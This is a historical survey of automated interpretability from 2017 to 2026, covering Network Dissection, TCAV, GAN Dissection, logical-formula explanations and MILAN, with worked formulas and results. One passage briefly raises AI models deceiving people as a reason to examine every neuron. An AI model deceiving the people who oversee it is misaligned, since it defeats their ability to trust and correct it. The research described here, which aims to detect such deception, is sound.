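# History of automated interpretability from 2017 to 2026

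## What automated interpretability explains, and how it was done by hand

Automated interpretability is the use of computer programs to work out what the parts of a neural network respond to or do. A neural network is a long calculation governed by millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by trial and correction but doesn't label them, so a network can sort photographs or continue a sentence without anyone knowing how. The field aims to supply the missing labels, called explanations. An explanation is a text, concept or formula meant to describe what some part of the network represents. The network under study is called the subject model. People originally did this labelling by inspection. Programs began to take over in 2017, and language models have done most of it since 2023.

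### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

People most often tried to explain a network's neurons. A network that sorts photographs has layers, each containing many neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron as taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applying ReLU, which turns any negative result into zero.

Suppose a neuron has inputs from three earlier neurons, which respond to wheels, windows and fur, and its weights for them are 1.0, 0.8 and −1.5. On a photograph of a car, the earlier neurons output 0.9, 0.5 and 0, so the weighted sum is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. On a photograph of a cat beside a window, they output 0, 0.5 and 0.8, so the sum is 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, which ReLU turns into 0. The result, 1.3 or 0, is the neuron's activation. Someone who saw only the photographs and the activations might guess that this neuron detects cars.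 These numbers are invented, but Olah and colleagues found car detectors built from wheel and window detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. In an image network, the same neuron runs at many positions across the picture, so its activation is a small grid of numbers that shows where it responded. Papers on image networks usually call neurons "units".

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back. Attention layers copy information from one token's stream to another's. Feed-forward layers process each token separately and contain the neurons. Each feed-forward layer typically has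 four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

What one such neuron does fits in a single formula. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the output of a feed-forward layer (leaving out a constant) as

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector that the layer reads for the current token. Neuron $i$ has a "key" $\mathbf{k}_i$, and the closer $\mathbf{x}$ matches the key, the higher the neuron's activation, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)$. The activation sets how much of the neuron's "value" $\mathbf{v}_i$ the layer adds to the stream. Geva and colleagues illustrate this with a key that matches text that describes a period of time and ends in "a". The corresponding value raises the probability that the next word is "while".

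So there are two things to explain about a transformer neuron, the text that activates it and the effect it has on the output, and the second doesn't simply follow from the first. Geva and colleagues compared the word that each value most favours with the word that actually came next in the text that activated the neuron most. In the lower ten of the model's 16 layers the two almost never agreed. In the upper layers agreement rose to about 3.5% of neurons, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority. (The comparison may be unfair to the lower layers, since it assumes that their vectors can be read directly as predictions of words.)

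Because an activation is a number, a researcher can also overwrite it while the network runs. Ablation means replacing a component's activation with zero, or with its average, to see how the output changes. For example, Olah said in the 2020 conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that InceptionV1, without its detector for right-facing heads and necks, misclassified animals that faced right. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. For a single neuron, this means raising or lowering one number.

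*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) gave an early and very clear example of a single unit with an identifiable meaning. The researchers trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, and found one unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. A simple threshold on that unit classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When they held the unit at +1, the network wrote positive reviews. At −1 it wrote mostly negative ones, though one sample begins by praising a "great little item". Changing the unit changed the output, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

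### Explanation by hand

Few neurons are this easy to interpret, and nobody had a list of what to look for. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues introduced an early approach that starts from an image and adjusts it step by step until it excites a chosen unit as much as possible. Zeiler and Fergus objected in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that this method requires a carefully chosen starting image and gives no information about the unit's invariances, which are the changes to an image that don't affect the unit's response.

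The alternative was to look at real inputs. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) ran a network over about 10 million image regions, sorted the regions by how strongly they activated one unit, and displayed the highest. These top-activating examples became the standard evidence for nearly all the work that followed. Some of the displays were easy to read, showing rows of people or printed text.

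Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, turned this kind of inspection into a procedure. The model they studied had been trained on 2.4 million photographs to classify scenes into 205 types, such as bedroom or art gallery, without labels for the objects in them. For each unit, the researchers took the images with the highest activations and found which region of each image mattered by covering small patches one at a time, at about 5,000 positions per image, and recording how much the activation changed. They then showed the top 60 regions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple colours and lines up to whole scenes. The researchers also included three images that clearly did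 not belong, to detect careless workers.

A unit's precision was the share of the images that fitted the theme. In each layer, around 60% of units had a precision above 75%. Early layers contained mostly detectors of colours and simple elements, and later layers had more detectors of objects and scenes. Among the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, Zhou and colleagues counted 15 that detected buildings, nine that detected people and six that each detected a different type of lamp, but 115 detected no object.

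A unit can have perfect precision of this sort, with lamps in all 60 of its top images, and still miss most lamps or respond almost as strongly to something else entirely. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this by testing object units on a separate set of 8,220 images in which people had already annotated the objects. Many units located their object well. This is a much better test, but it only works for themes that someone has annotated.

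Similar work on text soon followed. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) studied networks that read text one character at a time and carry forward a set of numbers, or "cells". They trained some on *War and Peace* and others on the source code of the Linux operating system, then coloured the text by a single cell's activation. One cell started high at the beginning of each line and decayed until the line ended, so it worked as a line-length counter. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or in the condition of an "if" statement. The quotation cell kept track over some 230 characters, even though the training procedure could directly pick up dependencies of at most 100. This is good evidence that such cells exist, which is what Karpathy and colleagues set out to show, but it gives little idea of what a typical cell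 does, since they picked the examples for being readable. *LSTMVis* (2016) presented an interactive tool for this sort of inspection, which a person still had to carry out.

### Where inspection by hand breaks down

Some neurons are hard to explain because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. As early as 2013, Girshick and colleagues displayed a unit that responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, described by Olah and colleagues, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite it contain whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny car fronts, so it isn't detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with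 five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. A leading hypothesis about the cause is superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

Even a neuron with one meaning can be hard to interpret. Olah points out that if the top-activating examples all show dogs' heads, the neuron might detect heads, snouts, or a texture of fur found only on heads. Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence that a family of neurons in InceptionV1 detects curves, and few explanations of a neuron since then have had as much support. They looked at weak responses as well as strong ones, tested the neurons on artificial curves, and rotated images to see when one neuron stopped responding and the next one started. They also set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand and checked that it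 behaved much like the original.

People can give this care to only a few neurons at a time. The convolutional layers in Zhou and colleagues' network had 1,376 units, few enough for crowd workers to examine. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, and after thousands of hours of study Olah judged in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of them quite well. Geva and colleagues studied a transformer with 65,536 neurons and had graduate students examine 160 of them, or about one in 410. For each neuron, a student read the 25 text fragments that activated it most and wrote down any pattern that occurred in at least three. The students found patterns for every neuron they examined, 3.6 on average. Only one student read each neuron's fragments, so the researchers couldn't check whether two people would have found the same patterns.

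The largest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons. At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need about 25 working years to inspect them all. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) states that manual inspection "doesn't scale well" to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

A small sample of neurons is not much use to researchers who worry about AI safety. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic note that people keep discovering new capabilities, some of them harmful, in models years after training. They hope that taking models apart could help explain such problems or even anticipate them. OpenAI gives the example of deception, which might be difficult to detect from a model's outputs alone. If some component inside the model were involved in deceiving people, there would be no reason to expect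 it among 160 neurons drawn at random, so a person or a program would have to examine every neuron in the model. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) cautions that the same understanding could also help people build more capable systems.

### Four choices

To automate interpretability, researchers have to specify what people did by hand. For every method, they must choose which component to explain, what evidence to show, what form the explanation takes and how to score it. Researchers working by hand had already made these choices, though not always deliberately.

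| Study | Component | Evidence | Form of explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Units of an image network | Top 60 image regions | Free wording, plus one of six levels | Share of images that fit the theme |
| Karpathy and colleagues | Cells of a character-level text network | Text coloured by activation | A short description | None |
| Radford and colleagues | One unit of a character-level text network | Activations on film reviews | One word, "sentiment" | Accuracy as a classifier, and the effect of fixing its value |
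| Geva and colleagues | Neurons of a transformer | Top 25 text fragments | One or more written patterns | Share of fragments that fit a pattern |

Neurons are the obvious component to explain because they are already distinct units in the network's design. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the field, also covers attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer), circuits of several components working together, and the directions learned by sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to break activations into simpler pieces.

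Top-activating examples are easy to collect and read, but they show only a neuron's strongest activations. A method can add inputs that activate the neuron weakly or not at all, or the words that the neuron makes the model more likely to output. The choice of dataset also affects the explanation. A neuron that responds to legal contracts will seem to respond to something else if the dataset contains only film reviews.

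The form of the explanation determines what a method can find. With a fixed list of concepts, a program can check every neuron against every entry, but it can't report anything missing from the list. To avoid this limit, Zhou and colleagues let their workers use any words they liked. But free text is vaguer, so two people may read the same sentence and expect different activations. A logical formula is more precise, at least if its terms are precise.

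Methods differ most in how they score explanations. Feldhus and Kopf sort the scores into five families. A second model can try to predict the component's activations from the explanation alone. A program can check whether inputs that fit the explanation activate the component more than other inputs do. A researcher can ablate or steer the component and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Researchers can also compare the explanation's wording with a reference description, or ask people what they think of it. An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, "phrases about time that end in 'a'" may predict a neuron's activations perfectly but leave out that the neuron makes "while" more likely. This explanation would pass a test on inputs but wouldn't help a researcher predict what happens when the neuron is switched off.

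## Matching neurons to a fixed list of concepts, 2017 to 2020

In 2014, someone still had to look at the images that activated a unit most to name what it responded to. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this step. It used images in which people had already marked where each object, texture or colour appeared, and measured how closely each unit's activations lined up with the marks. It then labelled the unit with the name of the best-matching concept. This made it possible to label every unit in one network after another without anyone inspecting them.

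### How Network Dissection labels a unit

The list of concepts comes from the Broden ("Broadly and Densely Labeled") dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. It covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, whole objects and scenes. Textures and scenes have one label for the whole image. The other concepts have labels for individual pixels, and a pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

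The program runs every Broden image through the network and records the activations, which for each unit form a small grid per picture. For unit $k$, it takes the activations at every position in every image and sets a threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% exceed. It then enlarges each grid to the size of the picture, interpolating between the grid points, and keeps the pixels whose value reaches the threshold. These pixels form a mask, $M_k(\mathbf{x})$, which marks where the unit responded strongly to image $\mathbf{x}$. The annotations supply a second mask, $L_c(\mathbf{x})$, for the pixels that show concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two masks:

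$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels in both masks, and the denominator counts the pixels in at least one. Both sums run over all images that have labels of the same category as $c$.

In an invented example, a unit's masks cover 50,000 pixels in total and lamps cover 30,000, of which 12,000 fall inside the masks. The union is 50,000 + 30,000 − 12,000 = 68,000 pixels, so the IoU is 12,000 / 68,000, or about 0.18. Ceilings cover 400,000 pixels, of which 15,000 fall inside the masks. This overlap is larger, but the union is 435,000 pixels and the IoU is only 0.03, so the program labels the unit "lamp". Researchers in 2014 used precision, the share of a unit's strong responses that fit a theme. Precision would have favoured "ceiling", at 30% against 24%,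 because unlike IoU it doesn't count the parts of a concept that the unit misses.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04. They measure a layer's interpretability by its number of "unique detectors", which is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector. The cut-off is lenient, since almost 96% of the combined area can lie outside the overlap. They report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. A unit with a low IoU can still be a fairly good detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit whose IoU with "airplane" was 0.09. A simple threshold on its peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy (guessing gives 50%) on a dataset that the network had not been trained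 on.

The 0.5% threshold matters more. A mask that covers 0.5% of the image area can't reach an IoU of 0.04 with any concept that covers more than about 12.5% of it, even if the mask lies entirely within the concept. The method therefore favours small, specific concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the original paper, tried other thresholds. At the strict threshold, one unit best matched paintings and another best matched horses, but at a looser one the best label for both was "brown". Both labels describe something real about each unit, though the label from the strict threshold describes only its strongest responses.

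### Checking the labels against people

Bau and colleagues tested the labels on a version of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, that had been trained to recognise scenes. People had already described its units for the 2014 study. For each unit, new raters on Mechanical Turk saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted, together with a phrase from either the program or a person. Without knowing the source, they voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. The researchers counted only "interpretable" units, meaning those for which other raters had confirmed the human description.

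| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human labels judged descriptive | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Program's labels judged descriptive | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

In the last layer, conv5, the raters accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the program's labels. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the list, which has too few colours and textures to describe what early units respond to. Even in conv5, Zhou and colleagues report that raters accepted only 39% of the program's labels for texture units, compared with 75% for object units. Some of the program's mistakes are understandable, such as labelling a unit "crosswalk" when people had described it as "horizontal lines".

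These are good results for a program that chooses from a list, but the test was narrow. Raters saw only the top-activating images, so they couldn't tell whether a label also fit images that activated the unit less strongly. The test also left out the 62 conv5 units without a confirmed human description, so it doesn't show how often the program gives a confident label to a unit that has no clear meaning.

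### The rotation experiment

Labelling single units only makes sense if the units are meaningful, and in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues had given a reason to doubt this. They found that random combinations of units looked as interpretable as the units themselves. If that were generally true, a unit would be one arbitrary direction among many, and its label would reveal little about how the network organises information.

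Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activations of AlexNet's conv5. At each position in an image, the layer's 256 activations form a vector with one axis per unit. A rotation replaces them with 256 new numbers, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. With only two units, a rotation by 45 degrees would turn the activations $a$ and $b$ into $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. If $a$ came from a cat detector and $b$ from a car detector, both new numbers would depend on both cats and cars. The next layer can reverse the rotation exactly, so the network can classify images as well as before.

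The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. If interpretable concepts lay in most directions, it would have had different detectors but about as many of them. With smaller rotations, the number fell less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number dropped in both. They also retrained the upper layers of a network on rotated activations and reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained without the rotation.

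The researchers took this as evidence that neurons are meaningful units. The rotation preserved the information and accuracy and changed only the axes, so the lost detectors must have depended on the axes that training had produced. This is a strong argument against the view that all directions are equally interpretable. However, the experiment compared neurons only with random directions, so it didn't test whether a carefully chosen set of directions would be easier to interpret than the neurons.

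How a network is trained also affects how well its neurons align with concepts. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets a network rotate the axes of its internal representation more easily as it learns. They also found that networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on single objects, and that a network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors. They could make these comparisons because labelling a network no longer took weeks of human work.

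### Concepts spread over several units

A layer with 256 units can't give a separate unit to each of 1,197 concepts. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, start from this counting argument and ask how much better a combination of units can locate a concept than the best single unit. They keep the thresholds from Network Dissection, so that at each position unit $k$ is either on ($m_k = 1$) or off ($m_k = 0$). For each concept they then learn a weight $w_k$ for every unit in the layer, using Broden's annotations, and mark a position as part of the concept when

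$$\sum_k w_k m_k > 0$$

Network Dissection corresponds to the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

On images held back from training, the learned combination matched or beat the best single unit for 91.6% of concepts in AlexNet's first layer and 75.7% in its fifth. It scored up to four times as high for some colours. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training images or very small objects, for which the weights were hard to learn. Fong and Vedaldi also varied how many units a combination could use. In the fifth layer, combinations located materials and parts best with 8 units, objects with 16 and colours with 128. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces* (2023) still used the 16-unit version as a baseline, along with Network Dissection.

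A single unit can also help to represent several concepts. One unit in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it helped to locate all three animals. Fong and Vedaldi also criticised showing only a unit's best images. When they scored images one at a time, the best single unit for a concept had an IoU of zero on many images that contained the concept, usually because its activation never reached the threshold. They proposed showing examples from every tenth of the range of scores, so that readers could also see the failures and the middling cases.

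A combination with hundreds of adjustable weights should do somewhat better than a single unit. Still, the result shows that information about most concepts is spread over several units, though not that the network itself combines the units in this way. There was also some support for studying single units, because in the fifth layer, for 82% of concepts, the units that did better on their own tended to get larger weights in the combination.

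### A direction for a concept the user chooses

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which lets the user supply the concept instead of relying on a fixed list. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, a user collects some pictures of striped things and some random pictures. The program records one layer's activations on both sets and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The concept's direction is the vector $\mathbf{v}$ that is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary in activation space and points towards the striped examples.

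The next step is to find out whether the network's output depends on that direction. Let $f(\mathbf{x})$ be the layer's activations on picture $\mathbf{x}$, and let $h$ be the network's score for "zebra" as a function of those activations. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is then

$$S(\mathbf{x}) = \nabla h(f(\mathbf{x})) \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

This is the rate at which the zebra score changes if one nudges the activations towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S(\mathbf{x})$ is positive. If a nudge towards stripes raises the zebra score in 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8, regardless of the size of the effect in each picture.

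Even a meaningless set of pictures gives some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures each time, and rejected concepts whose scores didn't differ consistently from 0.5. This test rejected "dotted" for zebras in one layer, despite its high score. Among the concepts that passed, stripes influenced the network's predictions of zebras, and red influenced its predictions of fire engines. The network also associated the concept "female" with aprons, which nobody had trained it to do.

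Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a problem with a known answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the image, some of them wrong, then removed the captions to measure how much each network relied on the picture. TCAV scores closely matched this measure. Fifty people looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a decision. They correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Another model, which graded diabetic eye disease, often rated mild cases as moderate. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade, which could help explain the error.

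TCAV tests whether a given concept influences a given decision by the model, which Network Dissection's IoU score does not measure. But TCAV doesn't explain individual neurons, and users can only test concepts they already have in mind.

### Switching units off and on

A high IoU shows only that a unit's activations correlate with a concept. A unit could activate on trees in every picture without the rest of the network using it. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks use such units by studying generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The generator's units act before the image exists, so they can't be detecting anything in it. A unit whose activations match the trees in the finished image may help to draw them, but the match alone doesn't prove it.

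Generated pictures come without annotations, so Bau and colleagues used a segmentation model, a separate network that labels each pixel of an image, to find the objects. They first matched units to concepts by IoU. One unit in a generator of dining rooms matched tables of many shapes and colours with an IoU of 0.34. Then they intervened. For a set of units $U$ and a concept $c$, they forced the units to zero in one copy of a picture and to a high value in another, and measured the average causal effect:

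$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(\mathbf{x}_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(\mathbf{x}_{\text{off}})]$$

Here $s_c$ marks the presence of the concept and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many pictures and positions. Objects usually depended on several units, and trying every set of 20 out of 512 would take too long. The researchers instead gave each unit a setting between 0 and 1, adjusted all the settings together to increase the effect, and kept the 20 units with the highest settings.

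Switching off 20 units in a model that generated pictures of conference rooms removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units were switched off. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared when their units were switched off. Switching on 20 door units in pictures of churches added doors to buildings, in a style that suited the building, but not to the sky or trees. So a label like "door" is correct but incomplete, since the units' effect depends on where in the picture they are switched on. The most practical result didn't require the labels. In about ten minutes, someone looked through the images that most activated each of 512 units and picked out 20 units whose images had visible flaws. With those units switched off, people preferred the new pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, while switching off 20 random units made no difference (49.9%).

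Ablation experiments had shown, puzzlingly, that removing one unit from a classifier hardly changes its overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed this but found that the same removal badly damages accuracy on a few classes, an effect that averaging over all classes had hidden.

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues followed this up in VGG-16, a larger classifier that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. They again used a segmentation model, which extended the list to 1,825 concepts, and loosened the threshold from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 1%. Then they removed units from the last convolutional layer and measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from everything else. Removing the four most important of the 512 units, which were labelled "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree", lowered the accuracy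 from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, barely better than guessing, while accuracy over all scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, the network still recognised ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy. Results were similar for the other scene types.

This is much better evidence than overlap alone, but it supports the labels only indirectly, because the researchers chose the ski-resort units by their effect on accuracy and read the labels afterwards. They tested the labels directly in the same paper's experiment on a church generator, where they chose units by their IoU with trees. Removing the top 20 units cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% and left the buildings intact. The generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees had covered. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must help generate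 trees too.

### Early counterparts in text

Researchers had started to match neurons in text models to concepts as well. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, worked from labelled properties of words, such as part of speech. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations of a translation model, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights towards zero, and ranked neurons by the size of their weights. For English parts of speech the classifier was 93.5% accurate with all neurons, 69.8% with only the top tenth switched on and 15.8% with only the bottom tenth. But when they retrained it on the bottom tenth alone, it recovered to 80.6%, so the information was widely spread. (Simply giving each word its most common tag is already 91.6% accurate, which makes it hard to know how much grammar these neurons represent.)

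Some properties, such as months of the year, needed just a couple of neurons, while nouns and verbs needed several dozen. The ten words that most activated one "month" neuron were the names of nine months and "presidential".

In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019), Na, Choe and colleagues took candidate concepts from a network's training sentences instead of a list drawn up in advance. For each unit of a translation or classification network, they broke the ten training sentences that activated it most into phrases, words and parts of words. They tested each candidate, such as "the ball", by repeating it to the length of an average sentence ("the ball the ball the ball...") and measuring the unit's activation. The three candidates with the highest activations became the unit's explanation. One unit got "legal", "law" and "legislative", although another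 of its top sentences was about the safety of animal feed and contained none of these words. Repeating a phrase makes candidates of different lengths comparable, but it also tests the unit on unnatural text. The candidates are also limited to strings that occur in the top sentences. For a unit whose top sentences shared a sentiment but hardly any wording, the method could only produce phrases that indirectly indicated the sentiment, such as "very disappointing".

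### Concepts missing from the list

Network Dissection needs its list of concepts because a photograph doesn't contain words that a program could use as candidates. Bau and colleagues wrote in the first paper that the method "works only as well as the underlying data set", because a unit that responds to something absent from Broden gets a low score even if its meaning is clear to a person. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that is hard to name and therefore easy to leave out. They add that a unit for something very specific, such as the leg of a wooden stool, may overlap too little with "chair" to count as a detector. From 2020, researchers combined listed concepts into logical formulas, which cover some of these cases, and open-ended descriptions cover more.

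*GAN Dissection* gives an idea of how much a fixed list of concepts can miss. Several people described each of 512 units in a generator of living room images, and for 201 units at least half of them used the same word. The program had no confident label for 47 of these units. One of the 47 consistently responded to the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, for which the segmentation model had no label. Raters judged the program's labels accurate for 149 of the other 154 units. The labels for the remaining five may have been based on better evidence than people had. People had labelled one unit "sofa" after seeing its top 20 images, but over 1,000 images the unit responded more often to ceilings.

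## Describing neurons with formulas and sentences, 2020 to 2022

In 2020, researchers began to move beyond labeling each neuron with a single concept from a fixed list. Some combined the listed concepts into logical formulas. Others trained a model to write descriptions, or matched neurons against thousands of ordinary English words. The new explanations were often more specific than the old labels, but they were harder to verify.

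### Logical formulas

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept Network Dissection's labelled pixels and IoU score but let the program join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One unit's formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which covers every pixel labelled as water or river unless it is also labelled blue.

A formula can raise the score, as in this invented example. A unit's masks cover 50,000 pixels. Water covers 60,000, of which 20,000 fall inside the masks, so the IoU is 20,000 / 90,000, or 0.22. Adding rivers brings in another 20,000 pixels, half of them inside the masks, which raises the IoU to 30,000 / 100,000, or 0.30. Excluding blue then removes 35,000 pixels, only 5,000 of them inside the masks, which raises the IoU to 25,000 / 70,000, or 0.36.

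The program can't try every formula, because there are about 12 billion ways to chain three of the study's 1,105 concepts using OR, AND and AND NOT. Mu and Andreas used beam search instead. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until it reaches a maximum length. Beam search can miss the best formula if that formula's first few terms score badly. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built a search that always finds the best formula of the permitted form. They found that when concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the earlier beam-search formulas were not the best available.

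Mu and Andreas explained the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained to recognise scenes. The average intersection over union (IoU) was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. The longer search also includes the single concepts, so the score was unlikely to fall, and 0.099 is still low. Individual cases are more persuasive. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, while a ten-concept formula that included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields reached 0.17.

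The researchers also read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% were polysemantic. For 28 units, the images had more in common than the listed words did. For example, a unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detected vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. So a formula can approximate a concept the dataset doesn't label, but a person has to look at the images to identify the concept and to distinguish such a unit from one that responds to three unrelated things.

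Mu and Andreas applied the same method to a network for natural language inference. This network takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the premise as implying the hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither. Most of the concepts were the presence of a common word or part of speech in one of the sentences. Many neurons followed crude rules. One was active when "man" appeared in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and another when the hypothesis contained "nobody". Both made the network more likely to output "contradiction".

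In the image network, predictions tended to be more accurate when the active neurons had high-scoring formulas (a correlation of 0.31), but in the language network they tended to be less accurate (−0.60). Mu and Andreas's explanation for the lower accuracy is that a language-network neuron that can be summarised in a few words is probably relying on a shortcut.

Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to find ways to fool the networks. A unit that contributed to the prediction "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, so they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, and the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". In the language network, they targeted the "nobody" neuron. The premise described three women preparing a meal, and the hypothesis was "The ladies are cooking." When they changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the correct answer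 became "neither", but the network predicted "contradiction". These examples tested whether the formulas could predict the networks' behaviour, which IoU does not measure. But Mu and Andreas built the examples by hand, so it is unclear how often a formula would lead to a successful attack.

Like the labels before them, the formulas described only each unit's strongest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) later grouped a neuron's activations into several ranges and searched for a formula for each range.

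### Sentences from a captioning model

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a method that writes a short description of each neuron in ordinary English instead of using a list of concepts. MILAN represents each neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions highlighted.

To train MILAN, the researchers showed such sets of images to workers on Mechanical Turk and asked them to summarise the highlighted regions in one sentence. Three people described each of about 20,000 units from seven networks, which gave 60,000 descriptions. The researchers then trained two models on these descriptions. A captioning model estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would give description $d$ to the set of regions $E$. A small language model estimates $p(d)$, the probability of that description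 regardless of the neuron.

Choosing the description with the highest $p(d \mid E)$ would favour bland phrases that fit almost anything. MILAN instead looks for high pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely a description is for these regions than in general:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

In practice this penalised common words such as "the" so heavily that the sentences were no longer fluent. Hernandez and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty with a factor $\lambda$, which they set to 0.2:

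$$\mathrm{wpmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The captioning model proposes 50 likely descriptions, and MILAN picks the one with the highest weighted score. One of the paper's examples is a neuron that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. Suppose the captioning model gives "animals" a probability of 0.05 and "grass near animals" 0.03, and their general probabilities are 0.05 and 0.0001. The captioning model alone would choose "animals". The weighted scores, using natural logarithms, are −2.40 for "animals" and −1.66 for "grass near animals", so MILAN chooses the more specific phrase.

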